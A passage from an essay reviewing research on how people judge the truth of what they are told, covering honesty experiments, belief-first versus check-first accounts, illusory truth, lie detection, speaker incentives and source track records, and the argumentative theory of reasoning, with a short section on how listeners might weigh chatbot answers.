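Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016), in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, describe how vigilant listeners could have produced speakers who are honest even when nobody is checking. They define honesty as forgoing a benefit to respect what others are due under some rule, which includes telling the truth. They start from the premise that people can often choose whom to cooperate with, and use "strategic vigilance" to mean the abilities people use to predict whether a potential partner will cooperate. In Martu society, for example, people most often chose to hunt with those who shared the most, rather than with the most skilled hunters.

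Someone who wants good partners to choose him, but behaves well only when he calculates that it will benefit him, will sometimes miscalculate. He may cheat because he thinks nobody is watching, and then find that his group shuns him. People also care about a partner's motives, because someone who is generous only out of self-interest may stop when his interests change. If they judge motives accurately enough, the best way to seem honest is to be honest. Natural selection could then favour people who want to be good partners for its own sake.

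Heintz and colleagues support this with experiments in which participants rolled a die and reported the result, knowing that some numbers paid more than others and that nobody else would see the roll. People lied, but usually not by much. In one study, only about 2.5% lied to get the maximum payment regardless of what they had rolled. The small lies were also hard to spot. In a follow-up to another of the studies, 61% of observers unfamiliar with the experiment would not have detected them. Heintz and colleagues conclude that people judge their own conduct roughly as a vigilant partner would, and cheat only as far as they can still think well of themselves. Participants who kept their lies believable were also using a rough idea of what an observer would accept.

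These experiments seem to support Michaelian, since people were fairly honest when no listener could catch them. But Heintz and colleagues can reply that people want to think well of themselves because their ancestors had vigilant partners. Both could be right, since conscience may stop people from lying today and may have evolved because listeners were vigilant.

An experiment could test what keeps speakers honest now. The same people would make claims to some listeners who can check those claims later and to others who can't, and the experimenters would separately vary the mental effort of lying. The results would favour Sperber if people lied much more to listeners who can't check, and Michaelian if their lying depended mainly on effort. The evolutionary claim is harder to test. The best evidence might come from communities where listeners have long been unable to check a certain kind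 of claim. If vigilance sustains honesty, speakers there should have become less honest in such claims over time, as they learned that nobody caught them.

### Truth or status

The philosopher Joseph Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, accepts that people are vigilant but denies that they are vigilant about truth. As he reconstructs the theory, its defenders reason that vigilance must have a purpose to be worth the effort, and assume that its only possible purpose is to sort good information from bad. He thinks people are too bad at sorting information for that to be the purpose of vigilance.

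Shieber's evidence includes research on lie detection, but he argues that people are often just as bad at judging competence. Antonakis and Dalgas asked adults and children to judge how competent politicians were from photographs alone, and these judgements predicted the results of real elections with over 70% accuracy. Since a face does not reveal intelligence, Shieber concludes that voters choose politicians on superficial grounds. He also points out that vigilance is older than language. Monkeys will give something up to look at pictures of higher-status monkeys, and they will act as if they know less than they do when a higher-status monkey is present.

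Shieber replaces the theory with what he calls Nietzsche's Thesis, that in conversation people care mainly about their own and each other's social status, not about truthfulness. He supports it with four puzzles from Simler and Hanson. People don't keep track of who owes whom a piece of news, prefer listening to talking, jump to whatever topic is most informative, or ask a new acquaintance for the most important thing she knows. They would do all of these things if they talked to exchange information. Shieber argues that people talk to impress others, and that they keep to the topic and make small talk to show an interest in the other person.

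Some of these puzzles are easier to explain than he suggests. Sperber and colleagues also think that speakers talk mainly to affect their listeners, so they can explain why people are eager to talk. Someone worried about her sick uncle has little use for the price of semiconductors in Singapore, however accurate it is. The election results are weak evidence about vigilance in general, because a single voter loses almost nothing by picking the worse candidate and has little reason to check. The same voter would probably look beyond the photograph when choosing a surgeon. Most of the evidence about lying and competence also concerns judgements based on people's faces and manner. A listener who is bad at such judgements can still notice that a claim contradicts what he knows, or that the speaker stands to gain from it.

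Shieber's case is stronger about reputations. Sperber and colleagues themselves say that people often accept a reputation only because everyone else does, and that a group may value an idea less for its truth than for marking who belongs. They think vigilance works mainly face to face and is "short-sighted" about what spreads through a whole population.

The two theories differ most clearly in what they predict when a high-status speaker makes a claim that would harm listeners if they wrongly believed it. If listeners care mainly about status, they should believe her about as readily as they would if a mistake were harmless. If they are vigilant about truth, they should check her claims more carefully the more a mistake would hurt them.

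## Checking a message against existing beliefs

Listeners can judge a few messages by their content alone. They can tell that "I am mute" is false when someone says it aloud, and that a speaker knows a little French when he says so in French. With most messages, the listener has to compare what he hears with what he already believes. He has too many beliefs to check them all, but Sperber and colleagues think he doesn't need to, because understanding a message already brings a few relevant ones to mind.

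### When a message doesn't fit

In one of their examples, a listener believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is only 22. To see why her remark matters, the listener recalls what he knows about Gil and that doctors train for many years. These beliefs and Lucy's remark can't all be true, and he finds the conflict just by working out what follows from her remark.

The listener's response depends on how much he trusts the speaker and how sure he is of his own beliefs. If a drunk in the street tells him that there is a white elephant around the corner, he can reject the message. If he had guessed from Gil's looks that Gil was in his early twenties, and Gil says he is 29, the listener corrects his guess. Lucy's remark is harder to deal with because he trusts her and was confident that Gil was a doctor. He is unlikely to give up his belief about medical training, the best established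 of the three, so he must either stop believing that Gil is a doctor or trust Lucy less. Sperber and colleagues expect him to make the smallest change that removes the conflict. If neither option is clearly better, he has to think it over consciously.

This kind of checking takes little effort because it uses only the beliefs that happen to come to mind, but it can therefore miss conflicts with other beliefs. If Lucy mentions that Gil is 22 while she and the listener are planning his birthday party, the listener may be thinking about candles and not Gil's job. The listener may then accept Gil's age and go on believing that Gil is a doctor, without noticing the conflict.

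### Do people believe first and check later?

The account assumes that a listener can understand and check a message before believing it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, argued that listeners accept a message first and can check it only afterward. They credited Spinoza with this view and Descartes with the opposite one, that people understand a statement before they decide whether it is true.

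Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library that contains a few novels. The librarian could put red tags on fiction and blue tags on non-fiction, or save work by tagging only the fiction. Under the second system, a new novel looks like non-fiction until the librarian has read and tagged it. If someone interrupts the librarian before then, the novel will be mistaken for non-fiction only under that system. Interrupting people while they learn that a statement is false should therefore show which system the mind resembles.

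In the experiment with supposed Hopi words, the 35 students were distracted by a tone that sounded three quarters of a second after the word TRUE or FALSE appeared. They had to press a button as soon as they heard it. Later they said whether each sentence had been true, false, unlabelled or not shown at all. The interruption reduced correct answers about false sentences from 55% to 35%, but made no real difference to answers about true ones (55% without it and 58% with it).

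The effect is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the 35% comes from about 70 answers. Correct answers fell by 20 percentage points, but "true" answers rose by only 12, from 21% to 33%, and that rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The other 8 points went to answers that don't suggest the student believed the sentence.

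In a 1993 follow-up, Gilbert's group had participants act as judges and read crime reports that mixed true and false statements, knowing which were which (Marsh and Yang, 2017). According to an essay on Read the Sequences, undistracted participants recommended 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 when they made it sound milder. Distraction made this gap much larger. These participants seem to have acted on statements they had good reason to ignore, which is harder to dismiss than a memory lapse about Hopi. Mercier (2017) lists the 1990 article among the academic sources of the claim that people are gullible.

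### What changes when there is something to check

*Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) explained why the Hopi result depended on uninformative sentences. If a sentence being false implies nothing else, a participant can remember only the sentence and that it was false, and an interruption may make him forget that it was false. But someone who learns that a man doesn't own a television can form an impression of him, perhaps as the bookish type, and remember that instead.

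In their first experiment, with 20 students, Gilbert's effect reappeared only for statements that were uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". In a second experiment, 16 students read statements about people in photographs, such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", and then decided as fast as possible whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. They took 626 milliseconds when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they didn't yet know. If people believed whatever they understood, the students should have taken about as long when they didn't yet know as when they knew the statement was true.

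In all these experiments, the statements were about invented words or strangers, so participants had no beliefs to check them against. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, gave 36 students statements on which people have firm beliefs, such as "soft soap is edible", and others on which they don't, such as "toothpaste contains sulphur". As in the Hopi experiment, each statement came with a label, and a tone sometimes interrupted the students. The interruption reduced correct answers about false statements from 55% to 45% when students had no firm beliefs, but only from 83% to 79% when they did, a drop that was not statistically significant.

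Another of their experiments tested whether people check statements when they have no reason to. Thirty-two students watched three-word sentences appear one word at a time and judged whether a word was spelled correctly, so the truth of the sentence was irrelevant to the task. When the last word was spelled correctly, they took 893 milliseconds to say so if the sentence was false and 744 if it was true. Apparently they had already begun to reject the false sentence, which interfered with answering "yes". Weaker associations between the words can't easily explain the delay, because Richter and colleagues had made sure the associations were about equally strong in true and false sentences.

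This supports Sperber and colleagues against Michaelian, who thinks plausibility checking takes too much effort to be common. But the students were quickly rejecting claims that nearly everyone already knew to be false, such as that soap is edible, and a deceiver is unlikely to make claims like that. She has more to gain from claims on subjects her listeners know little about, and distraction still did some damage with those claims.

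### A partly credulous mind

Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, defend a version of Spinoza's view that leaves room for vigilance. They think the mind accepts every statement it represents by default, and that a separate mechanism can then reject the statement with attention and effort. They base this partly on evolution. Perception seldom misleads, so animals could safely believe what they perceived, and humans needed a way to reject information only once they began to communicate in more complex ways. On this view, vigilance evolved later than default acceptance, and people use it mainly when they expect someone to challenge their beliefs. A religious believer at dinner with two famous atheists will examine everything they say, but may accept a remark about the population of Norway without checking it.

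Porot and Mandelbaum also cite a finding by Brashier and colleagues (2021) that labelling headlines as true or false works better just after people have read them than while they are reading. Their explanation is that reading a startling headline takes up the attention people need to reject it. This is plausible, but people may also remember a correction better once they have formed an opinion of the headline.

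Some critics reply that distracted participants merely guess "true" when unsure, rather than believing the false statements. The Hopi experiment gives some evidence against this, because when students claimed to recognise a sentence they had never seen, they called it false more often than true. Porot and Mandelbaum add that a habit of guessing "true" would be no better than gullibility.

Their view conflicts most clearly with the evidence on distraction. They hold that people under mental load cannot use the rejection mechanism, but the students in Richter's experiments went on rejecting familiar falsehoods while pressing a button whenever a tone sounded. That is a light load, and a heavier one might have stopped them. The students might also have believed for a fraction of a second that soap is edible before rejecting the idea. That would be very hard to rule out, but such a brief belief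 would do a listener little harm.

The evidence also shows a limit to Mercier's prediction that people whose filters fail will fall back on their existing beliefs, which they can do only if they have beliefs about the subject. When they had none, distraction made them somewhat more likely to mistake false statements for true ones.

### Discounting advice

Experiments on advice measure how much weight people give to their own beliefs when neither side is obviously wrong. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that when people made an estimate and then heard an adviser's, they gave more weight to their own. For example, if someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1830, hears 1880 from an adviser, and moves 30% of the way towards the advice, their new answer is 1845. Many such experiments have found a shift of roughly that size. In a later study, Yaniv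 found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate.

Giving advice less weight than their own estimate makes people only slightly less accurate than weighting the two equally. Suppose that both people's estimates are typically off by 10 years and that their errors are independent. A simple average of the two would typically be off by 7.1 years. Giving the advice a weight of 30% instead of 50% raises the typical error to √(0.7² × 10² + 0.3² × 10²), or 7.6 years, which is still much lower than the 10 years for either estimate alone.

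It is riskier to give advice even less weight when it is far from one's own estimate. Such advice is more likely to be badly wrong, but the listener's own estimate may be the one at fault. If someone's guess about a date is off by a century, accurate advice will differ from it by a century, and he will discount that advice when he needs it most.

### Claims that become familiar

People also tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues reported it in 1977. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found the effect even for claims that participants knew to be false. Repeating statements such as "a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots" made them seem truer even to people who could say the skirt is called a kilt.

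This is hard to explain with the theory of plausibility checking, since these people knew enough to reject the claim. A common explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Ease is a reasonable sign if most of what they hear repeatedly is true, but seeing the same sentence twice in an experiment gives them no new evidence for it.

Porot and Mandelbaum think the simplest explanation for this effect of repetition is that exposure to a claim causes belief. They report that in a 2018 study by Pennycook and colleagues, seeing a fake headline once roughly doubled the share of people who later called it true. Repetition evidently weakens the check against existing beliefs, but people usually still reject the claim. If the share who call the headline true rises from 5% to 10%, for example, 90% still reject it after seeing it again.

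### True and false news

The largest body of evidence on how well people judge content comes from studies of news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, combined experiments from 67 articles, in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), a large difference. They were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (*d* = 0.32), so they tended to err towards disbelief. They were more sceptical of news that went against their politics (*d* = 0.78), but Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that such news made them worse at telling true from false.

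People therefore seem much better at judging news than at spotting lies from a stranger's manner, probably because they can compare a news story's claims with what they know. But these experiments may overstate how well people filter news in daily life, for two reasons. First, the experimenters asked participants to judge accuracy, and Porot and Mandelbaum cite work by Pennycook and Rand showing that people share stories they might disown if they stopped to consider whether they were true. Second, the false stories were ones that fact-checkers had already exposed. A speaker who chose her falsehoods to suit a particular audience would presumably deceive people more often than these stories did.

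### A surprising truth and a falsehood that fits

Suppose Gil really is a 22-year-old doctor, because he started university as a child. Lucy tells a listener that Gil is 22. The listener is sure Gil is a doctor, and thinks one doctor in a thousand is that young. He trusts Lucy, and thinks she would be 100 times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. Her remark raises the odds from 1:999 to 100:999, so he should give it a probability of only 9%. He has reasoned correctly but rejected a true message from a reliable speaker, and he will probably trust her a little less. If a second person as reliable as Lucy independently told him the same thing, the probability would rise to 91%, but it would stay at 9% if that person had only heard it from Lucy.

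Suppose that Gil is 27, and somebody says he is over thirty. The listener already thought this 60% likely, since many doctors are. Even if this speaker, like the used-car seller, is only twice as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 3:2 to 3:1. The listener is now 75% confident in a falsehood from a poor source, compared with 9% for the truth he heard earlier from a good source.

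He applied the same rule correctly both times. He measured how well each message fitted his beliefs, which is a good guide to truth only when those beliefs are accurate and the speaker hasn't chosen the message to match them. A message can pass this check even if the fit isn't exact. Marsh and Yang note that people tolerate an error less the more blatant it is, so small errors often get through. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

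Falsehoods that fit listeners' existing beliefs can do serious harm. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) discusses the false belief that childhood vaccinations are linked to autism, which led some parents not to vaccinate their children. Parents often first notice signs of autism at about the age when children receive several vaccines, so the claim fits what some of them have seen. Once they believe it, plausibility checking gives them a reason to doubt a doctor who says that vaccines don't cause autism.

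## Judging the source: competence, honesty and lie detection

A parent who doubts what a doctor says about vaccines may still accept it if he has good reason to think she knows the subject and means well. The first judgment is about competence, or how likely a speaker is to know the answer. The second is a separate judgment about benevolence, or how much the speaker cares about what happens to the listener. Benevolence matters because a speaker who cares has less reason to mislead.

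A speaker can lack competence or honesty without lacking both. A grandfather who recommends a share to his grandson wants him to prosper, but may know nothing about the company. A mechanic knows whether a car needs new brakes, but earns more if the customer thinks it does. The grandfather could be wrong in either direction, so his grandson learns very little from the tip, whatever it is. The mechanic would lie only by saying that the car needs new brakes, so the customer can believe her if she says the old ones will last another year.

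### How children choose whom to believe

Children seem to prefer information from kind speakers before they understand lying. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies of children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred what a benevolent speaker told them to what a malevolent one did. In the second, the experiment with the lying puppet, only children of four and over recognised the puppet's statements as false. In the third, the experimenters told children only that the speaker intended to deceive them, and the children had to recognise the lie without further help. They began to do so at around four and kept improving until about six.

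A more difficult part of judging competence is noticing whether a speaker knows the limits of her knowledge. A well-calibrated speaker is confident when she knows the answer and hesitant when she doesn't. Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, tested whether listeners keep track of this. An informant picked out one of two blocks as the one that made a machine play music, and said either that she knew or that she was guessing. An assistant then showed that she was wrong. Her block failed six times out of six, and the other block worked every time. Later the informant came back with two new blocks and said that she knew which one worked.

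Adults were less likely to believe her this time if she had also claimed to know the first time. The odds that they chose her block were about a third of the odds when she had admitted to guessing. When the evidence against her was weaker, her earlier confidence made no clear difference, perhaps because a knowledgeable speaker can still be unlucky.

Young children were more forgiving. Three-year-olds who had seen the informant proved wrong still chose her new block about 80% of the time, while three-year-olds who had seen no evidence chose the block she endorsed 85% of the time. In another version, two informants had made the same mistake, one confidently and one as a guess, and then confidently disagreed about new blocks. Adults favoured the one who had guessed, but four-year-olds chose between them at about chance. Gelpí and colleagues conclude that four-year-olds track how often a speaker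 is right, but not how well her confidence matches her knowledge. The age at which this changes is uncertain, because Kushnir and Koenig found that four-year-olds did distinguish a confidently wrong informant from one who had admitted ignorance.

Children also confuse incompetence with dishonesty. Gelpí and colleagues describe a game in which an informant keeps giving wrong answers about where a sticker is. Young children learn to reject her answers but often think she isn't very clever, while adults think she is deceiving them. At five or six, children still defer to someone who claims to know how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. Around six, they begin to prefer vigilant informants to gullible ones, which helps when an informant is only passing on what somebody else told her.

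### What the speaker stands to gain

About 50% of people in an international poll said they trusted teachers, and 12% said they trusted politicians. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, think differences like this come from what listeners infer about a speaker's motives. In their model, the speaker wants the listener to do whatever gives the highest value of

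λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

where λ measures her benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one.

Suppose one of two credit cards would save the listener £100 more than the other, but he doesn't know which. His friend does, and she earns a bonus if he signs up for the first card. She gives his interests four times the weight of her own, so λ is 0.8. If the first card is worse, recommending it costs him £100, which counts as 80 for her, while a bonus of *B* pounds counts as 0.2*B*. She will recommend the worse card only if the bonus is above £400. A stranger with a λ of 0.2 would do so for any bonus above £25. If the bonus is £100, the friend's recommendation is good evidence that the card is better, but the stranger's is no evidence, because he would have recommended it either way.

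The listener in the model reasons backwards in this way, using Bayes' rule. A recommendation might be due to the card's quality or to the bonus, so a larger bonus makes the recommendation weaker evidence of quality. The model also assumes that speakers don't follow their interests perfectly, so trust falls gradually as the bonus rises instead of vanishing at a threshold.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger experiments with this kind of model. In the first, 626 people in the United States considered advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. Those in the credit card group imagined a recommendation from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would receive either no bonus or one of $10, $100 or $1,000. People thought less of the card as the bonus rose, but the bonus mattered less when the adviser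 was close to them. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus, the correlations between average ratings and the model's predictions ranged from 0.94 to 0.99.

Those correlations don't favor the Bayesian model over a much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from her benevolence and explained the same share of the variation in people's answers, about 32%. The second experiment, with 555 people, tested the two against each other by letting the listener gain when the speaker did, for example by splitting the bonus. A larger bonus then increased trust, as the Bayesian model predicts, whereas the simple rule predicts that it would still reduce trust. People evidently don't treat every incentive as a reason for suspicion. They may still be using simple rules, with a different one for each situation, as the researchers acknowledge.

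The experiments made the listener's task easier than usual. Participants knew exactly how large the bonus was. In the second experiment, the researchers also explained beforehand that both sides would gain from it, and they excluded 83 people who didn't understand this. The results show that people reason sensibly about incentives they know of. A speaker can avoid this kind of vigilance by not mentioning what she stands to gain.

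### Learning from a source's record

Listeners who don't know a source's motives can still learn how far to trust it if they later find out what was true. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) had people judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. In each round, participants saw how five experts at a news station had voted, said how confident they were in each policy, and then learned the right answer. They did this for 28 rounds with each of four stations, and had to work out what each station was like.

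The table shows the chance that each expert votes blue, and the probability that a listener who knew these chances should assign to blue being the better policy. Before the vote, the two policies are equally likely to be better.

| Station | Votes blue when blue is better | Votes blue when green is better | Probability of blue after 3 blue votes of 5 | Probability of blue after 4 blue votes of 5 |
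|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% | 25% | 4% |
| Biased towards blue | 90% | 50% | 19% | 68% |

The random station is incompetent, so a listener can only ignore it. The opposite station behaves like a well-informed liar, and a listener who knows to reverse its reports can learn as much from it as from the helpful station. The biased station is the hardest to interpret. Its experts nearly all vote blue when blue is better, so a bare majority for blue suggests that green is better.

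The 123 participants in the first experiment learned to follow the helpful station, largely discount the random one and reverse the opposite one. They had more trouble with the biased station. After three blue votes, they thought on average that the two policies were about equally likely to be better, when they should have been fairly sure that green was better.

In a second experiment, 111 people never learned the right answer and saw only the votes of another panel that was as reliable as the helpful station. For the first half of their rounds with the opposite station, they did worse than chance because they believed it. By the last rounds they were roughly ignoring it. On average they showed no sign of noticing the biased station's slant, although an ideal learner would have done nearly as well with this feedback as with the right answers.

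Schulz and colleagues also estimated that, before any experience of a station, people expected each expert to be right about 60% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second. That expectation is sensible if most sources are helpful, but it makes people slower to detect a dishonest source when feedback is poor. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often worse than in the second experiment, and a self-interested source is more likely to slant its reports than to reverse them. The stations also never changed their behaviour, unlike a deceiver who builds up a clean record to exploit it.

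### How well people detect lies

A listener who meets a stranger has no record to go on, so he may try to judge her honesty from the way she speaks. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages that lasted just under a minute. On average, people were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61.3% of the true messages but only 47.6% of the lies, which is slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

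Few people, if any, have a special talent for detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes an analysis of individual scores by the same two researchers. The best scores were around 75%, no better than the luckiest guessers would have managed, and experienced judges were no more accurate than inexperienced ones.

Participants in most of these experiments had nothing to gain by being right, but rewarding accuracy doesn't seem to help much. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded 200 video accounts of a news event, half of them true and half false. Viewers with an incentive to guess correctly still did little better than chance. The students had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. If speakers generally overestimate how well listeners can detect lies, they may lie less than they otherwise would.

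Being more suspicious does not help either. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more lies also tended to reject more truths. The groups differed much more in how readily they called something a lie than in how well they could tell lies from truths.

These results are poor partly because lying has few reliable outward signs. DePaulo and other colleagues examined 158 possible cues in 120 studies, and nearly three quarters had no relation to deception. Many people also rely on the wrong cues. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact.

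Bond and DePaulo trace this stereotype to a double standard. People think of other people's lies as shameful, so they expect a liar to look tormented, but they see their own lies as minor and necessary and tell them without much anxiety. Most liars therefore don't look tormented, while an honest person may when a lot depends on being believed. An innocent suspect who is terrified of prison, for example, can look guiltier than a practised fraudster. In the experiments, speakers with a strong motive to be believed seemed more deceptive.

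Software has not done much better with the same material. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had a language model judge people's honesty in 12 studies, and its best result was 57.7%. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was small, and newer systems have long since overtaken it, so this is weak evidence about what a machine could detect.

### Belief by default

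The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people are poor lie detectors because they seldom look for lies. According to his truth-default theory (Levine, 2014), people normally presume that what others tell them is honest. He considers this adaptive because it makes communication efficient and most of what people hear is true. Michaelian's view that listeners believe by default is very similar.

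Levine measures truth bias as the share of messages that a person judges honest. In his own research this share is always above half, and in Bond and DePaulo's data it was about 57%. Whether this is a bias depends on how many of the messages are honest. Nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies, so people who judged 57% of the messages honest were a little too trusting. If 90% of the messages had been honest, people who judged only 57% honest would have been much too suspicious.

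The share of lies also affects how accurate a listener appears to be, since

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

The table compares three listeners. The first has the average scores from Bond and DePaulo's data. The second is more trusting and recognises 80% of truths but only 30% of lies. The third believes everything.

| Share of lies | Average participant | More trusting listener | Listener who believes everything |
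|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 49% | 35% | 10% |

The first two listeners score almost equally well in a standard experiment, but the more trusting one is right much more often in a mostly honest world. He would do far worse than the other among habitual liars. Even high accuracy doesn't protect a listener from a harmful lie. If one statement in ten is a lie, a listener who believes everything is right 90% of the time but never catches a lie.

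Accusations are also unreliable where lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are lies. The average participant would correctly call 48 of them lies, but would also call 348 of the 900 true messages lies. Only 12% of his accusations would be right, compared with 10% if he accused people at random.

### Why evidence works better than manner

A listener learns little from a speaker's manner. The average participant judges 47.6% of lies and 38.7% of truths to be lies, so by Bayes' rule, the impression that someone is lying should multiply the odds of a lie by only about 1.2.

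Suppose that an employee says he was at home on Tuesday, and his employer thinks there is a 10% chance that he is lying. If he seems shifty, she should raise that only to 12%. Suppose she then finds a petrol receipt with his signature, from another city on the same day. If such a receipt is 50 times as likely to turn up when he is lying as when he is telling the truth, it would by itself raise the chance of a lie from 10% to 85%. He can also practise looking calm, but he may not know that the receipt exists.

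Knowing the circumstances also helps. Levine holds that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, so a listener can start by asking whether the truth would have served the speaker just as well. An employee who had no reason to hide a trip probably didn't lie about it. Levine and two colleagues reported in 2010 that people detect deception more accurately when they can compare what someone says with its context, which most lie-detection experiments leave out.

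These methods take time, and they work best when the evidence doesn't come from the speaker. If the employee produces a receipt himself, his employer has to consider whether he forged it or chose it from several because it supported his story.

### Confidence and what it costs

Confidence is a more useful cue than nervousness because a speaker who misuses it may lose trust. Before seeing any evidence, 97% of the adults in Gelpí's first experiment chose the block that a confident informant recommended, compared with 79% when she said she was guessing. A confident speaker therefore has more influence, but if she is wrong, she can't say she was only guessing. Vullioud and colleagues argued in 2017 that confidence is a kind of commitment that listeners can hold the speaker to, and found that confident speakers who prove wrong lose more trust than less confident ones.

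If this penalty is large enough, it discourages bluffing. Suppose an adviser gains 1 unit of extra influence by sounding confident, but loses 4 units of future influence if she turns out to be wrong. An adviser with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.6 units on average by sounding confident, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Sounding confident benefits her only if her chance of being right is above 75%, so a listener can take her confidence as a sign that she is at least 75% sure.

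Like the penalties for lying, the penalty for confident mistakes deters less when mistakes are harder to discover. If only a quarter of a speaker's mistakes come to light, she does better to sound confident whatever she knows, and the listener can no longer learn anything from her confidence. He should therefore give confidence the most weight on subjects where he will soon learn the answer, and little weight when the speaker will be gone before he does.

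### When the speaker is a machine

A listener can't see a text chatbot's face or hear its voice, but he loses little, because those cues barely help him judge whether people are honest. If the machine has a synthetic voice, its designers can make it sound warm or calm whatever it says, so he has even less reason to rely on its tone. He also has less reason to rely on its friendliness. People in the credit card experiments trusted a close friend more than a stranger because they expected a friend to care about them. A machine can use friendly language with anyone, without the shared history that makes a friend's concern believable.

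A language model can also produce confident language as easily as tentative language, and if users discover its mistakes and leave, any loss falls on the company behind it. Gelpí and colleagues cite research in which adults noticed some aspects of a language model's accuracy and calibration, but relied on it more when it gave explanations, whether or not its answers were right.

A machine's track record may be easier to check than a person's, because many users can ask the machine the same question and compare its answers with the facts. That record becomes less informative when the company changes the model.

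Motives are harder to judge. A customer can guess that a salesman earns a commission, but a chatbot's recommendations may serve the company that built it, the business that deployed it or an advertiser. Someone who would discount a stranger's advice because the stranger stood to earn a $1,000 bonus can't discount a chatbot's recommendations for the same reason if he doesn't know that anyone is paying for them.

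## Evaluating arguments

A customer who can't tell who is paying for a chatbot's recommendation can still ask for reasons. Suppose a notorious liar says that 391 is not a prime number. Her saying so gives the listener no reason to believe it, but if she adds that 391 is 17 times 23, he can do the multiplication and doesn't need to trust her. Sperber and colleagues count logical proofs among the few messages that are believable whoever sends them. They quote the philosopher Paul Grice, who noted that someone presenting a logical argument expects her premises, rather than the listener's trust in her, to persuade him.

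### Why a speaker gives reasons

Most everyday arguments are looser than a proof. In an example that Sperber and colleagues adapt from Grice, Andy and Barbara are in Boston, gossiping about their friend Steve. Andy says Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. She says instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and if he hasn't, he will probably take her word for them. Either way, he may well conclude from them that Steve is seeing someone there.

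Listeners check a claim's plausibility only against the beliefs that come to mind, so Barbara mentions Steve's frequent visits to New York to give Andy a belief that supports her claim that Steve has a girlfriend. Suppose Andy had put the chance of a girlfriend at 20%, and that such visits are four times as likely if Steve has one. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so Andy should now think it 50% likely. In a second version, Andy mentions the visits himself without seeing why they matter, and Barbara only has to point out that a girlfriend would explain them. He doesn't need to trust her about anything, because she gives him no new information.

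A speaker can try to increase a listener's trust, for example by mentioning that she is a doctor. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, describe argument as the alternative when she can't. She offers premises that the listener already believes or will accept on trust, and shows him that accepting them but rejecting her conclusion would be less coherent than accepting both. If the conclusion is true, both sides gain, because she convinces him and he learns something he would otherwise have dismissed.

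### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean reaching a conclusion while being aware of the reasons for it. Someone who sees a friend's coat in the hall and thinks that she must be in, because she never goes out without it, is reasoning in this sense. Hearing her voice and knowing at once that she is in the house doesn't count.

People often fail simple logical problems when they reason alone, and they often use reasoning to justify what they already thought. This is surprising if reasoning exists to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions, as the traditional view has held since ancient Greece. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose remarks open *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2011), called this a puzzle that had long troubled his field.

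Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. Speakers use it to find arguments that will convince others, and listeners use it to judge those arguments and change their minds only when they should. On this theory, people can also use reasoning for other purposes, though it is less well adapted to them.

The theory predicts that people will be biased when they produce arguments and demanding when they judge other people's. A speaker who wants to convince someone needs arguments for her own side, so she should mostly look for those. Psychologists call this tendency confirmation bias and usually treat it as a flaw. Sperber and colleagues think it can save effort when people disagree but all want the right answer. Each person looks for arguments for their own side and checks the other side's, so nobody has to search for both. When a group already agrees,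 nobody checks the arguments, and the group's views tend to become more extreme.

Confirmation bias is weak evidence for the theory, because psychologists had long known about it and had other explanations. A better test is whether people who argue badly are still good at judging arguments.

### Alone and in groups

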